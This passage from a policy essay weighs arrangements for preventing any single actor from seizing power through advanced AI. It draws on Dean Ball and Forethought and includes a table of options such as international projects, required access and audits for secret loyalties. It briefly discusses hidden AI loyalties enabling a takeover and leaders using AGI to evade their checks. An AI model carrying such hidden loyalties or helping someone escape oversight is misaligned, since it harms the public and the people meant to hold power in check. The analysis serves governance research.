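One way to judge these arrangements is by whether they prevent any single actor or small group from dominating the rest, which is the balance Dean Ball wants in his August 2026 essay *Introducing Intelligence Age*. Ball says America's founders thought of power as something like a solar system, in which large and small bodies hold one another in their orbits, rather than as something to spread as widely as possible. He discussed the concentration of power again in a September 2026 interview with Agenda Pública.

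Ball thinks a few serious risks require collective action, but wants it to be as narrow as possible. Elsewhere, he wants laws to favour individuals and small organisations. When an AI system does something that could seriously harm bystanders or their property, he wants investigators to be able to trace the action to a responsible person or organisation. He also wants people to be able to use AI anonymously in many settings. Ball admits these aims can conflict and doesn't yet say how he would reconcile them. He leads a team at OpenAI that works on the company's policy and internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026).

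His standard counts against a single project under one government, and against publishing every dangerous model. It is harder to apply to an international project in which one member has 52% of the votes. It also leaves open how to keep a balance once one party starts to pull ahead.

Ball cites Madison's doubt that "parchment barriers" can hold back people who want power. Hadshar and Davidson likewise ask what would stop a single project from ignoring its checks and balances once it was powerful enough. Forethought warns of the same problem in companies, where, after building AGI, a chief executive could outwit the board, collude with the largest shareholders or stop obeying them.

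Forethought argues that safeguards can help even if leaders might later try to remove them. Some need more than one party's consent to remove, such as the terms of a contract between a developer and a government. Others protect powerful people, who would fight to keep them. Many leaders might seize power only if it were easy, so even a removable safeguard could prevent some coups. And leaders who don't yet know who will be strongest have a reason to agree on limits now.

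The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic partly undermines the first reply. The department couldn't rewrite the contract alone, but it could punish Anthropic and sign with OpenAI. The other replies depend heavily on timing, because a leader is more likely to accept a limit before gaining a decisive lead than afterwards. It therefore matters who could remove each safeguard and whether anyone has tried a similar one.

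| Arrangement | Main benefit | Main cost or risk | Who could end it | Anything similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project that only trains | Easier oversight, cheaper AI if officials control the wholesale price | One body trains every frontier model | The government that created it | Some electricity markets |
| International project | Joint oversight, harder for one country to seize control | Members share a monopoly | The United States, by leaving and taking over the data centres on its territory | Intelsat |
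| Open Global Investment | Wider ownership, including abroad | Harder for a state to take control in an emergency | The host government | Publicly traded companies |
| Required access | Less rent, less exclusive access | More copies to steal, more users to watch | Lawmakers, but nobody can recall weights already sold | AT&T's patent licences |
| Public compute | More independent researchers | More sites to oversee | Whoever sets the budget | Isambard-AI, the American pilot |
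| Several suppliers, divided command | Harder for one person to control an army | Slower orders, more systems to inspect | The head of government, unless the law prevents it | Several suppliers, but no full division of command |
| Audits for secret loyalties | Better oversight, lower risk of a hidden takeover | High costs for small developers | The developer, if audits are voluntary | METR and Apollo's evaluations |
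| Windfall clause | Shares extreme profits | Little effect before the threshold | The developer and its investors | OpenAI's former profit limit |
| Public wealth fund | Shares rising company values | Weaker regulation, and concentrated command if the fund votes | Lawmakers | Norway's fund |

Most existing AI safeguards are easy to abandon. A company can end a voluntary audit when the agreement expires, and a government can cut a research budget. The safeguards that would be hardest to undo keep important resources outside the leader's control, through rival developers with comparable models, chips in several countries, or model weights the leader has already sold. These would give other parties some means of resisting a leader who ignored the rules, but only if those parties had enough computing power to use the models. The drawback is that nobody can recall a model held by others if it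 turns out to be dangerous.
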